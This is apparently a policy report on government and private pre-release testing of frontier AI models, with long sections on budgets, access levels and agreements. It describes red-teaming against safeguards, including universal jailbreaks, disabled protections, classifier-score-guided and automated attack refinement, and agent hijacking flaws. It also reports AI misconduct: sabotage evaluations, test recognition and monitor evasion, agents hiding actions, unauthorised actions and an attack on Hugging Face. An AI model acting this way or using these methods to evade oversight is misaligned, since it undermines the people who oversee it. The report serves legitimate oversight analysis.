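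Public tests also carry a risk of contamination. If the questions or their solutions are in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Partly to avoid this, UK AISI had written or commissioned 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. Contamination would produce such a gap, but the samples were small and the private tasks may have been harder. UK AISI took the result as some reassurance that contamination had not produced its overall findings.

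Most tasks in the private suite were at the two lowest skill levels. Only two were at expert level, and none was at the level of a state-backed hacking team, the kind of attacker a government would worry about most. The suite was still hard enough for o1, which failed more than half of the apprentice tasks, but a slightly more capable model would have needed harder ones. Cybench left more room to measure improvement, since no model solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the first human team to solve them longer than 75 minutes.

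UK AISI expanded its suite quickly between the reports. It added three families of software and reasoning tasks, including one in which the agent has to keep a program working while an adversary tries to stop it. It also raised the number of attempts at "Bugged Tools", a family of tasks about coping with faulty software, from 1,000 to 10,000. In November the institute had acknowledged data problems that are fairly ordinary for a new laboratory, such as not running some tasks the intended number of times and possibly recording technical failures as failures by the model.

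The institutes could also call on other parts of government. For the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian networks, joined US AISI's experts in reading transcripts of the hacking attempts. They commented on how realistic the tasks were and what the models' strengths might mean for real attacks. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Britain's Home Office advised on the wording of the private set of criminal requests.

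Because of this help, a count of an institute's own staff understates what it can do, provided that the other agencies can spare the people. It is less clear how much the transcript review added, because the published report lists the subjects the specialists considered but not their conclusions.

### Time, money and the early version of o1

The institutes described their access only as a "limited period", and neither has published its length. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which was compiled with the help of an AI model and some checking by hand, lists the known testing windows but has no figure for either joint test. US AISI and UK AISI in one place date the version of Sonnet they tested to 10 October, twelve days before its release. If Anthropic finished this version on that date, the institutes had it for at most twelve days before release.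 The date may be a mistake, though, because the same sentence calls it a release date.

The closest comparison is METR's testing of two related OpenAI models a few weeks earlier. According to miclchen, METR had access to o1-preview for six days and to a smaller model, o1-mini, for twelve.

The time available affected the testing. In the Sonnet test, UK AISI followed its automated hacking tests with manual probing, in which a person gave the model hints or corrected its approach to find out how much help it needed. Sonnet found two of the three flaws in one difficult task but could not exploit the crucial one even with hints. This is more informative than recording only that the model failed, because a real attacker can supply the missing step. The hacking section of the o1 report includes no manual probing of this kind. UK AISI wrote that, given the time constraints, it could not assess the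 upper limit of o1's abilities. On one point it relied on earlier testing of o1-preview and assumed that o1 would behave similarly.

US AISI did not repeat its twenty-answer method on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. It would have taken 12,000 runs for each model, compared with 660 for the cloning questions. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it, and they warned that a user willing to spend more might get better results.

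A further difficulty in the o1 test was that OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and an agent can't do much if the software fails to recognise its commands. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they thought a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. The problem may explain why o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts at the "Bugged Tools" tasks, while o1-preview, an older and generally weaker model, succeeded in 73 per cent. Without those tasks, Sonnet's lead over o1 in software engineering would shrink from 17 points to about 12.

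OpenAI's safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), confirms that the institutes tested a version of o1 but does not include their results. OpenAI distinguishes between a near-final version of the model and the one it released on 5 December, which was better at following instructions and formats. It considered the changes small enough for its earlier tests of dangerous capabilities to remain valid. That is reasonable for tests of what the model knows, but less convincing for agent tests, where one badly formatted command can end an attempt. OpenAI has not said which version the institutes received, but the faults the institutes describe suggest that it was the near-final version or an earlier one.

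The early version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the release. This was an advantage for measuring abilities. It may also be why the institutes did not repeat their jailbreak tests on o1, as the results would have had little bearing on the released model.

The depth of access to Sonnet is less clear. US AISI graded the jailbreak answers with a "helpful-only" version of the upgraded model, a version without refusals that Anthropic had not made public. The institutes do not mention using this version to test for dangerous abilities, and they do not describe any fine-tuning or study of the model's internal activity. This is still more access than some observers had assumed a few months before. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the June version, guessed that UK AISI had received only the shallowest access to that model, on the grounds that Anthropic would otherwise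 have mentioned it.

### What the institutes held back

UK AISI tested both models in biology and published none of the results. Both reports state that the institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and neither gives a reason. The most likely reason is that a detailed account of where a model helps with dangerous biology would be useful to someone planning an attack. The results could also have been politically awkward or unfinished, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

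The missing British results matter because the published American tests did not cover the most serious risks. US AISI and UK AISI noted in November that the LAB-Bench questions covered practical research, not plainly dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. If the British tests did cover them, the most important findings of the exercise may be unpublished. A reader who judged UK AISI by its published work would conclude that it could not test for biological risk, but the reports show only that it chose not to publish.

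In both reports, the institutes warn readers not to take the published findings as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They tested a few abilities, at one point in time, with methods that were still changing. A judgement about safety would also have to consider who might misuse the model, what other protections the developer has in place and how much harm could follow.

Release also did not depend on passing the tests. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, after receiving the institutes' initial findings, even though both institutes could routinely bypass the model's safeguards. It may have judged that the risk was low at Sonnet's level of ability, and the institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. The reports do not record any advice to delay the release, and neither institute had the legal power to require a delay.

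## Tests with deeper access, 2025–2026

By mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had added more safeguards to their newest models. They let the two state institutes examine these safeguards and gave them access to unfinished safeguards, versions of the models without safeguards, and company documents.

Both developers published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are short statements that refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The details therefore come from the developers, who had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. UK AISI does confirm that it had "in-depth model access", including private tools and details of the safeguards.

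### OpenAI's agent and its biological safeguards

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and websites for a person. UK AISI tried to get past ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff learn how the system worked, and it later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but after more analysis they found a way around those protections. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within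 one business day.

UK AISI's project began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It also showed the testers the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. During testing, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and it switched off some of the other protections so that UK AISI could probe the rest separately.

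Suppose, for example, that a product has three layers of protection: the model's own refusals, a filter on user inputs and a filter on model outputs. Each layer stops nine attempts in ten, independently of the others. With all three on, a tester succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts (0.1<sup>3</sup>), and a failure does not show which layer stopped the attempt. With two layers off, the tester needs about ten attempts to get past the remaining one, or about thirty to get past each of the three in turn. The real reduction is smaller, because a prompt that beats each layer alone may not beat all three together, so the tester still has to try the combination. But the developer would probably ban an ordinary user long before the thousandth attempt.

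UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. Others described faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content through without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI corrected the configuration, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters, and UK AISI then tested the new version. The two teams met about once a week.

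According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were much stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI and UK AISI's tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. They tested several versions, before and after release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

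Anthropic gave the testers prototype classifiers, along with models at every level of protection from none to full. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. They also received documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and on the exact kinds of request that Anthropic prohibits.

The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, whereas a user of the finished product learns only whether a message got through. The scores let testers tell whether a small change to a blocked message had brought it closer to getting through.

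The institutes found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually. In one case it decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the underlying fault. The testers also built software that improves a weak attack by repeated trial, and used it to produce an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still working on its response to that jailbreak when it published its account.

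Anthropic gives no success rates and does not separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's. The ChatGPT Agent case is better evidence of what CAISI can do alone.

### What an ordinary account might have found

CAISI's staff attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, which weakens the result as evidence that deep access helps testers. A skilled team with an ordinary account might have found the same flaws, though it would have lacked CAISI's early look at the design. The attack depended at least as much on staff who understood both conventional computer security and AI as it did on access.

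The evidence that deeper access helped is stronger for the work on biological safeguards and classifiers. OpenAI writes that UK AISI found some failures that would have been "much more difficult" to find without its access and expertise. This leaves open whether an outsider would have found them eventually, with more time and effort. Neither company compared two equally skilled teams, one with an ordinary account and the other with scores and documents. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many of the dozen or so reports depended on the extra access.

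Testers cannot answer some questions with only a customer account, however many attempts they make. For example, customers cannot detect a flaw in a prototype until the developer releases the product.

Deep access can also make a product look easier to attack than it is. OpenAI points out that real attackers cannot read the monitors' reasoning or switch off the bans. Testers have to attack the final version with all its safeguards on to learn how well it resists attack.

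In April 2026, UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in the model's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. UK AISI needed a working copy of the release version and enough time to attack it, and access to the model's weights would not have helped much.

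### UK AISI's tests of pre-release models in 2026

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives detailed results but does not state the level of access, so readers cannot tell whether the institute had the version that Anthropic's selected partners used or one with fewer safeguards.

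The test had two parts. In the first, the model attempted hacking challenges of the kind used in 2024, at four levels of difficulty. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. This is the average of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

In the second part, the model had to break into simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges". One of these, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture completely. UK AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.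 It got stuck in the office computing part of the network, so the result is little evidence either way of its ability to attack the equipment itself.

Each attempt at a range could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached this limit, so the score is probably below what a better-funded attacker could achieve. But neither range had defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

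A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's results, in which the model completed "The Last Ones" six times in ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" three times. The rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" could be due to chance, because Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a 37 per cent chance of a gap at least this big between two equally capable models. The "Cooling Tower" completions are stronger evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before.

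These results show how far UK AISI's tests had advanced since 2024, when its hacking suite had only two expert-level tasks. The institute made this progress by building harder tests and paying for much longer runs. Anthropic's access made the tests of Mythos Preview possible, but the institute built the simulated networks itself.

UK AISI also tests how models behave when nobody asks them to do harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants with opportunities to sabotage safety research. One was a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 from before its release, and the others were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

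The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. However, the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, and a model cannot sabotage a task it refuses to do. A helpful-only version might have done the work, but it could behave differently from the model that customers use, so fewer safeguards do not necessarily make this kind of test more informative.

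The AI Security Institute expanded the study in April 2026 with pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, which it tested alongside Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Kirk, Souly and colleagues describe two of the evaluations in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The first gives the model an opportunity for sabotage without suggesting it. The second gives the model a record of earlier reasoning and actions that begin to sabotage safety research, and tests whether it continues. This lets the testers study behaviour that a model might almost never begin by itself, but a model that continues the sabotage would not necessarily have started it.

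The institute reports early access for this study, which is not necessarily deep access. A snapshot lets testers start before release, but they might use it just as a customer uses the finished model. The institute's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra went further in one respect, because OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, were off. With the filters on, an attack could have failed either because the model lacked the skill or because a filter stopped it.

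### Whether API access is enough for an audit

Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A tester who sees only outputs can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess why the model answered as it did. With the weights, the tester can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the answer and use this to search for failures directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities the model does not show in conversation, and examining the model's internal activity can help explain a failure.

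The September 2025 accounts support part of this argument. The institutes benefited from having more access than an ordinary API gives, but neither company lists weights or internal activity among what it supplied. The institutes still found serious flaws. For testing safeguards, most of the benefit may come from documents, scores and the ability to switch protections on and off, which are easier to provide than weights.

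The case for deeper access is stronger for systems that customers never use. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to some of its technical staff. No test through the public API could have examined that system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

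Another difficulty is that some newer models can recognise a test. METR (2026) observed this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation it was in. If a developer keeps training models and checking them with the same monitoring system, the models may get better at evading the monitor without behaving any better. Ordinary test results could look the same whether the models' behaviour had improved or only their evasion had. METR argues that outsiders can rule out evasion only with deep access to a company's internal systems.

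The models that Souly and colleagues tested were much worse at recognising tests, doing little better than chance when asked to sort records of real use from records of evaluations. The two findings come from different models and methods, so they do not show a trend by themselves, but they suggest that the problem deserves more attention now than it did in 2024.

Security is one reason developers have for refusing deeper access, since a model with fewer safeguards can do more damage if something goes wrong. OpenAI has disclosed two incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside testers' cyber evaluations, under conditions that included reduced safeguards. UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026, when models took unauthorised actions during cyber evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that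 the institute has since worked on its monitoring and on isolating models from outside systems. They also placed a range of models in similar situations to see whether others would behave as Mythos 5 had.

These incidents are a good argument for better isolation, but they do not show that testing is safer when only the developer does it. OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that same month.

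Another reason is that developers worry an evaluator who has worked inside the company could take its methods to a rival, according to CNA. In the summer pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. Such rules reduce the risk of copying, but researchers can still remember what they have read.

Lack of staff may be the strongest argument against giving every institute full access. Two METR employees and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack over six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. UK AISI could probably make some use of a model's weights, but a small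 institute might learn more from an extra week with a helpful-only version.

Graded access addresses these objections by giving testers only as much access as a particular question requires. The AI Assurance Levels proposed in 2026 run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Researchers have also drawn up levels to match the European Union's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. Under such schemes, a developer could not meet a demand for the highest level by offering a week of API access, and testers could check a content filter without the model's weights.

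### The November 2026 agreements with private assessors

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026 that four private organisations would work inside the company. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce study whether AI systems are safe, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

The access sounds broad. OpenAI lists "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", among other things, in a passage that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes. But each assessor gets only what OpenAI and the assessor agree its work needs. The terms quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower and vary a good deal:

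- Apollo Research is to send six people for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They get selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that the monitors flagged.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did during training.
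- Transluce is to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire is to analyse the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

None of these descriptions gives a particular assessor access to source code, although it appears on OpenAI's general list.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report. Transluce takes no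 payment for the work.

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the agreements fall well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce also says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

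The assessors get much more time than outside testers usually have. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, according to miclchen.

The table compares what the companies reported giving to government institutes in 2025 with what OpenAI and Transluce announced for the private assessors.

| Material | Government institutes, 2025 | Private assessors, November 2026 |
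|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only models | UK AISI at OpenAI; CAISI and UK AISI at Anthropic | Not mentioned |
| Safeguard prototypes | UK AISI at OpenAI; CAISI and UK AISI at Anthropic | Not mentioned |
| Hidden reasoning | UK AISI, from OpenAI's monitors | Transluce, from several models |
| Checkpoints from a training run | Not mentioned | Apollo Research and METR |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Apollo Research |
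| Source code | Not mentioned | On OpenAI's general list only |
| Model internals | Not mentioned | Goodfire |

On this evidence, no government institute is known to have as much access to a company's training process as Apollo Research and METR were promised. UK AISI's pre-release snapshots come closest, but a snapshot doesn't show how training produced the model. The institutes may have received more access confidentially. They may also have needed training data less, because they were testing whether an attacker could get past the safeguards, while Apollo Research wants to know whether training encouraged a model to deceive its developer.

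### Depth compared with number

Depth of access reflects the testing a state body does more closely than the number of agreements does. CAISI had agreements with the same two companies in 2024 and 2025. Its published tests in 2024 used public benchmarks, but a year later it was helping to test unfinished safeguards at Anthropic. Recording its access would show that it had become able to investigate new questions, which the unchanged number of agreements would not.

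But depth of access is harder to observe. UK AISI gave exact scores for Mythos Preview without saying what kind of access it had, so anyone rating that test by depth would have to guess or leave a blank. Depth can also vary between tests under the same agreement, with a shallow test in April and a deep one in September. The levels of access do not form a single scale, either. Apollo Research can look at training data, and UK AISI has tested OpenAI's safeguards with account bans turned off, but neither kind of access can replace the other.

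The depth of access shows only what the developer provided. Norland's first-year access would score well above that of an ordinary account, although its institute had no biologist to use it.

When the depth of access is known, it is the better of the two indicators, and it is more useful alongside the number of days, the version tested and any changes the developer made. Those changes are good evidence of capacity because they depend on what the testers did with their access. Anthropic would have had little reason to restructure its safeguards if the institutes had not found a real weakness in them.

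## The May 2026 US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had signed access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They raised the number of announced US agreements from two to five, including the renegotiated deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. NIST said CAISI had already completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

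CAISI was doing this work on about $10 million a year, its director was only weeks into the job, and it had published few of its results. An observer who saw only the agreements would probably conclude that American testing capacity was growing quickly.

### What the agreements allow

In March, NIST (2026) described CAISI's memoranda in slides for an advisory committee. The memoranda give CAISI "privileged access" to models before and after release, and let it share its results confidentially. They also waive the developer's terms of service, so that CAISI's staff can jailbreak a model and probe it for security flaws, which could lose an ordinary customer their account. These details would go in the depth row of the coding sheet, although NIST did not say whether every memorandum includes all of them.

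The same slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". The GSA is the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing. Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and the GSA would make four, so the "3" probably refers to the labs alone. If so, a third developer had signed by March without an announcement, and one of the "new" agreements in May may have been at least several weeks old. But the slide is terse, and the number may refer to three kinds of partner.

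Later in May, the Commerce Department without explanation removed the section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. There is no sign that the agreements themselves lapsed.

Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering requiring government clearance for new models. As with the 2024 memoranda and California's bill, the companies may have signed partly because they preferred a voluntary agreement to a government requirement.

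NIST also wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", meaning computer systems approved for secret information. Testers need these systems for secret questions, such as some about nuclear weapons, which they cannot send to a developer's ordinary servers. The announcement does not show that anyone had run a classified test by May. CAISI's task is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies would probably do much of the classified work.

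### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI works with those agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the members at its founding in November 2024: the Departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy (including ten laboratories) and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

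The members agreed to lend CAISI experts and equipment, develop new tests with it and carry out joint red-teaming. This could add a great deal to a small centre. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024), and CAISI could not afford to employ a comparable range of scientists.

It is hard to tell how much help CAISI gets from other agencies, because NIST says only that their evaluators "may participate" in tests and that they regularly give feedback. An agency counts as a member of TRAINS whether it lends three biologists for a month or only sends someone to a meeting. The number of member agencies, like the number of access agreements, therefore doesn't show how much each one contributes to testing.

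### Budget, staff and computing power

CAISI's regular funding has not grown. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) and the same amount in each of the two previous years. For 2026 this was a maximum, since Congress's wording, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, was "up to $10,000,000".

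CAISI also had a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the loan at $10 million over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which brings the total to about $15 million a year. NIST's 2025 accounts include a $4.3 million transfer from the GSA for "IT modernization", which is probably part of this loan.

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the budget as $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer uses the $15 million figure and puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. The loan accounts for most of the difference. The lower figure may also have been right in November 2026, when it was published, because the two-year loan had ended by then.

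The staff numbers are less certain. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the equivalent of 82 full-time staff in 2026 for NIST's whole AI programme, of which CAISI is only a part. Two rough estimates for CAISI are possible:

- IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It then adds 10 per cent for overheads, and on top of that 10 per cent for contracts and 8 per cent for computing. On those ratios, $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $1 million of computing, and $10 million for about 22 people and $0.7 million of computing.
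- NIST asked for another $16 million for 2027, which would pay for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year along with equipment and contracts. At the same ratio, CAISI's existing base of $11 million would support about 17.

CAISI therefore probably has between 17 and 33 paid staff. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which fits this range if the comparison is between technical staff. Some people who work at CAISI may not be on its payroll, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites experts to come as guest researchers.

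No public figure exists for CAISI's computing power. The $1 million above comes from a think tank's ratios, not CAISI's accounts. Developers may supply some computing free when CAISI tests their closed models, but CAISI still has to use its own processors or another agency's to test open-weight models.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Most of the technical jobs in NIST's request for 2027 pay about $144,000 to $169,000.

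### Proposals for more money

The president's request for 2027 would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 positions, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, probably because of rounding. IFP notes that the administration prepared this request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. IFP estimates that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one that could carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million.

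Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, that would make CAISI permanent in law and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced it in June. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would require. According to Transformer, a House rule capped the bill's authorisation at $20 million.

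An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, but the Senate's spending bill for the Commerce Department was still a committee draft on 12 November, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026). Past requests are a poor guide to what CAISI will get. In March 2024 NIST (2024) asked for an extra $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards, but the centre received $10 million the next year.

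### Changes in leadership

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he lost the job after the White House realised where he had worked. Chris Fall replaced him about a week later, announced the May agreements and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

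CAISI's reporting line also changed. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, so its chain of command may already have been unsettled when NIST announced the new agreements. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally.

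Critics told the Associated Press they feared political interference in the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Neither would directly affect how well an engineer can test a model, but a test is less useful to the state if a political office can soften the result before other agencies see it.

Losing experienced staff would reduce capacity more directly. The Associated Press mentions departures but not how many people left or what their roles were. In July, Transformer still described CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

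### Forty evaluations on a small budget

The first agreements were announced on 29 August 2024, a little over 20 months before 5 May 2026, so 40 evaluations come to about two a month. At $10 million a year, CAISI would have received about $16.8 million in that time, or about $420,000 per evaluation. Each part of this calculation depends on an assumption.

The budget is the easiest figure to correct. If the loan added $5 million in each of the two fiscal years, the total rises to about $25 million and the cost per evaluation to $0.62 million.

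CAISI also spends money on work such as writing guidelines, building new tests and tracking foreign AI. IFP estimates that a fully funded centre would spend about a quarter of its programme costs on running evaluations and monitoring the field. If CAISI divides its money the same way, it has about $160,000 for each evaluation, enough to pay five or six people for a month. That would cover automated tests and some manual probing, but not a long study with human participants for every model.

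It is also unclear what NIST counts as one evaluation. Its March slides list four kinds: automated tests of general ability, national security tests with other agencies, rapid tests of Chinese models, and tests of how well AI agents resist attack. An automated test might take a few days and a national security test several weeks. NIST may count each area tested as a separate evaluation. US AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas and o1 in three, so those two models could count as two evaluations or seven. At that average of 3.5 evaluations per model, 40 evaluations would cover only 11 or 12 models.

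| Assumptions | Pace | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year, all spent on evaluations | 2 evaluations a month | $0.42 million per evaluation |
| Loan included | 2 evaluations a month | $0.62 million per evaluation |
| Loan included, a quarter spent on running evaluations | 2 evaluations a month | $0.16 million per evaluation |
| Loan included, each subject counted separately | About 1 model every 2 months | $2.2 million per model |

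The count's starting date is also uncertain. NIST wrote "to date", so the total might include tests from before August 2024, which would mean a slower pace of testing.

It is also unclear whether all 40 evaluations took place under access agreements. Read literally, "such evaluations" excludes CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models, because the phrase follows a sentence about the agreements. In that case, if OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with agreements for most of the period, CAISI completed about one evaluation a month for each. This is probably more often than either company released a major model, so the total may include repeated tests of the same system, such as successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. If NIST used the phrase loosely, the 40 include tests of the Chinese models, and fewer than 40 depended on the agreements.

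These figures exclude contributions from other agencies. If each of ten TRAINS agencies lent CAISI one full-time specialist, at IFP's rate of $350,000, their help would be worth $3.5 million a year, about a third of CAISI's regular budget. The actual amount could be much smaller, or larger if the national laboratories supply computing.

### How many evaluations the public could check

By 5 May 2026, at least six pieces of CAISI's testing work had some public record. Four were evaluations that NIST published or listed: the two joint tests of 2024, an earlier report on DeepSeek's models and the April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the detail about the other two, the work on ChatGPT Agent and on Anthropic's classifiers, came from the companies. Only four of the six involved an access agreement. If NIST's sentence is read literally, the public therefore knew something about roughly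 one in ten of the evaluations.

CAISI had good reasons not to publish some of its other evaluations. A report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans, and CAISI's memoranda provide for confidential sharing of results. NIST did not expect to publish most of the evaluations. Its budget request set a target of four published reports on advanced models in 2027, or eight with the extra $16 million. At two evaluations a month, four reports would cover about one evaluation in six, and eight would cover one in three. NIST made these plans before the administration stopped CAISI's public reports in June.

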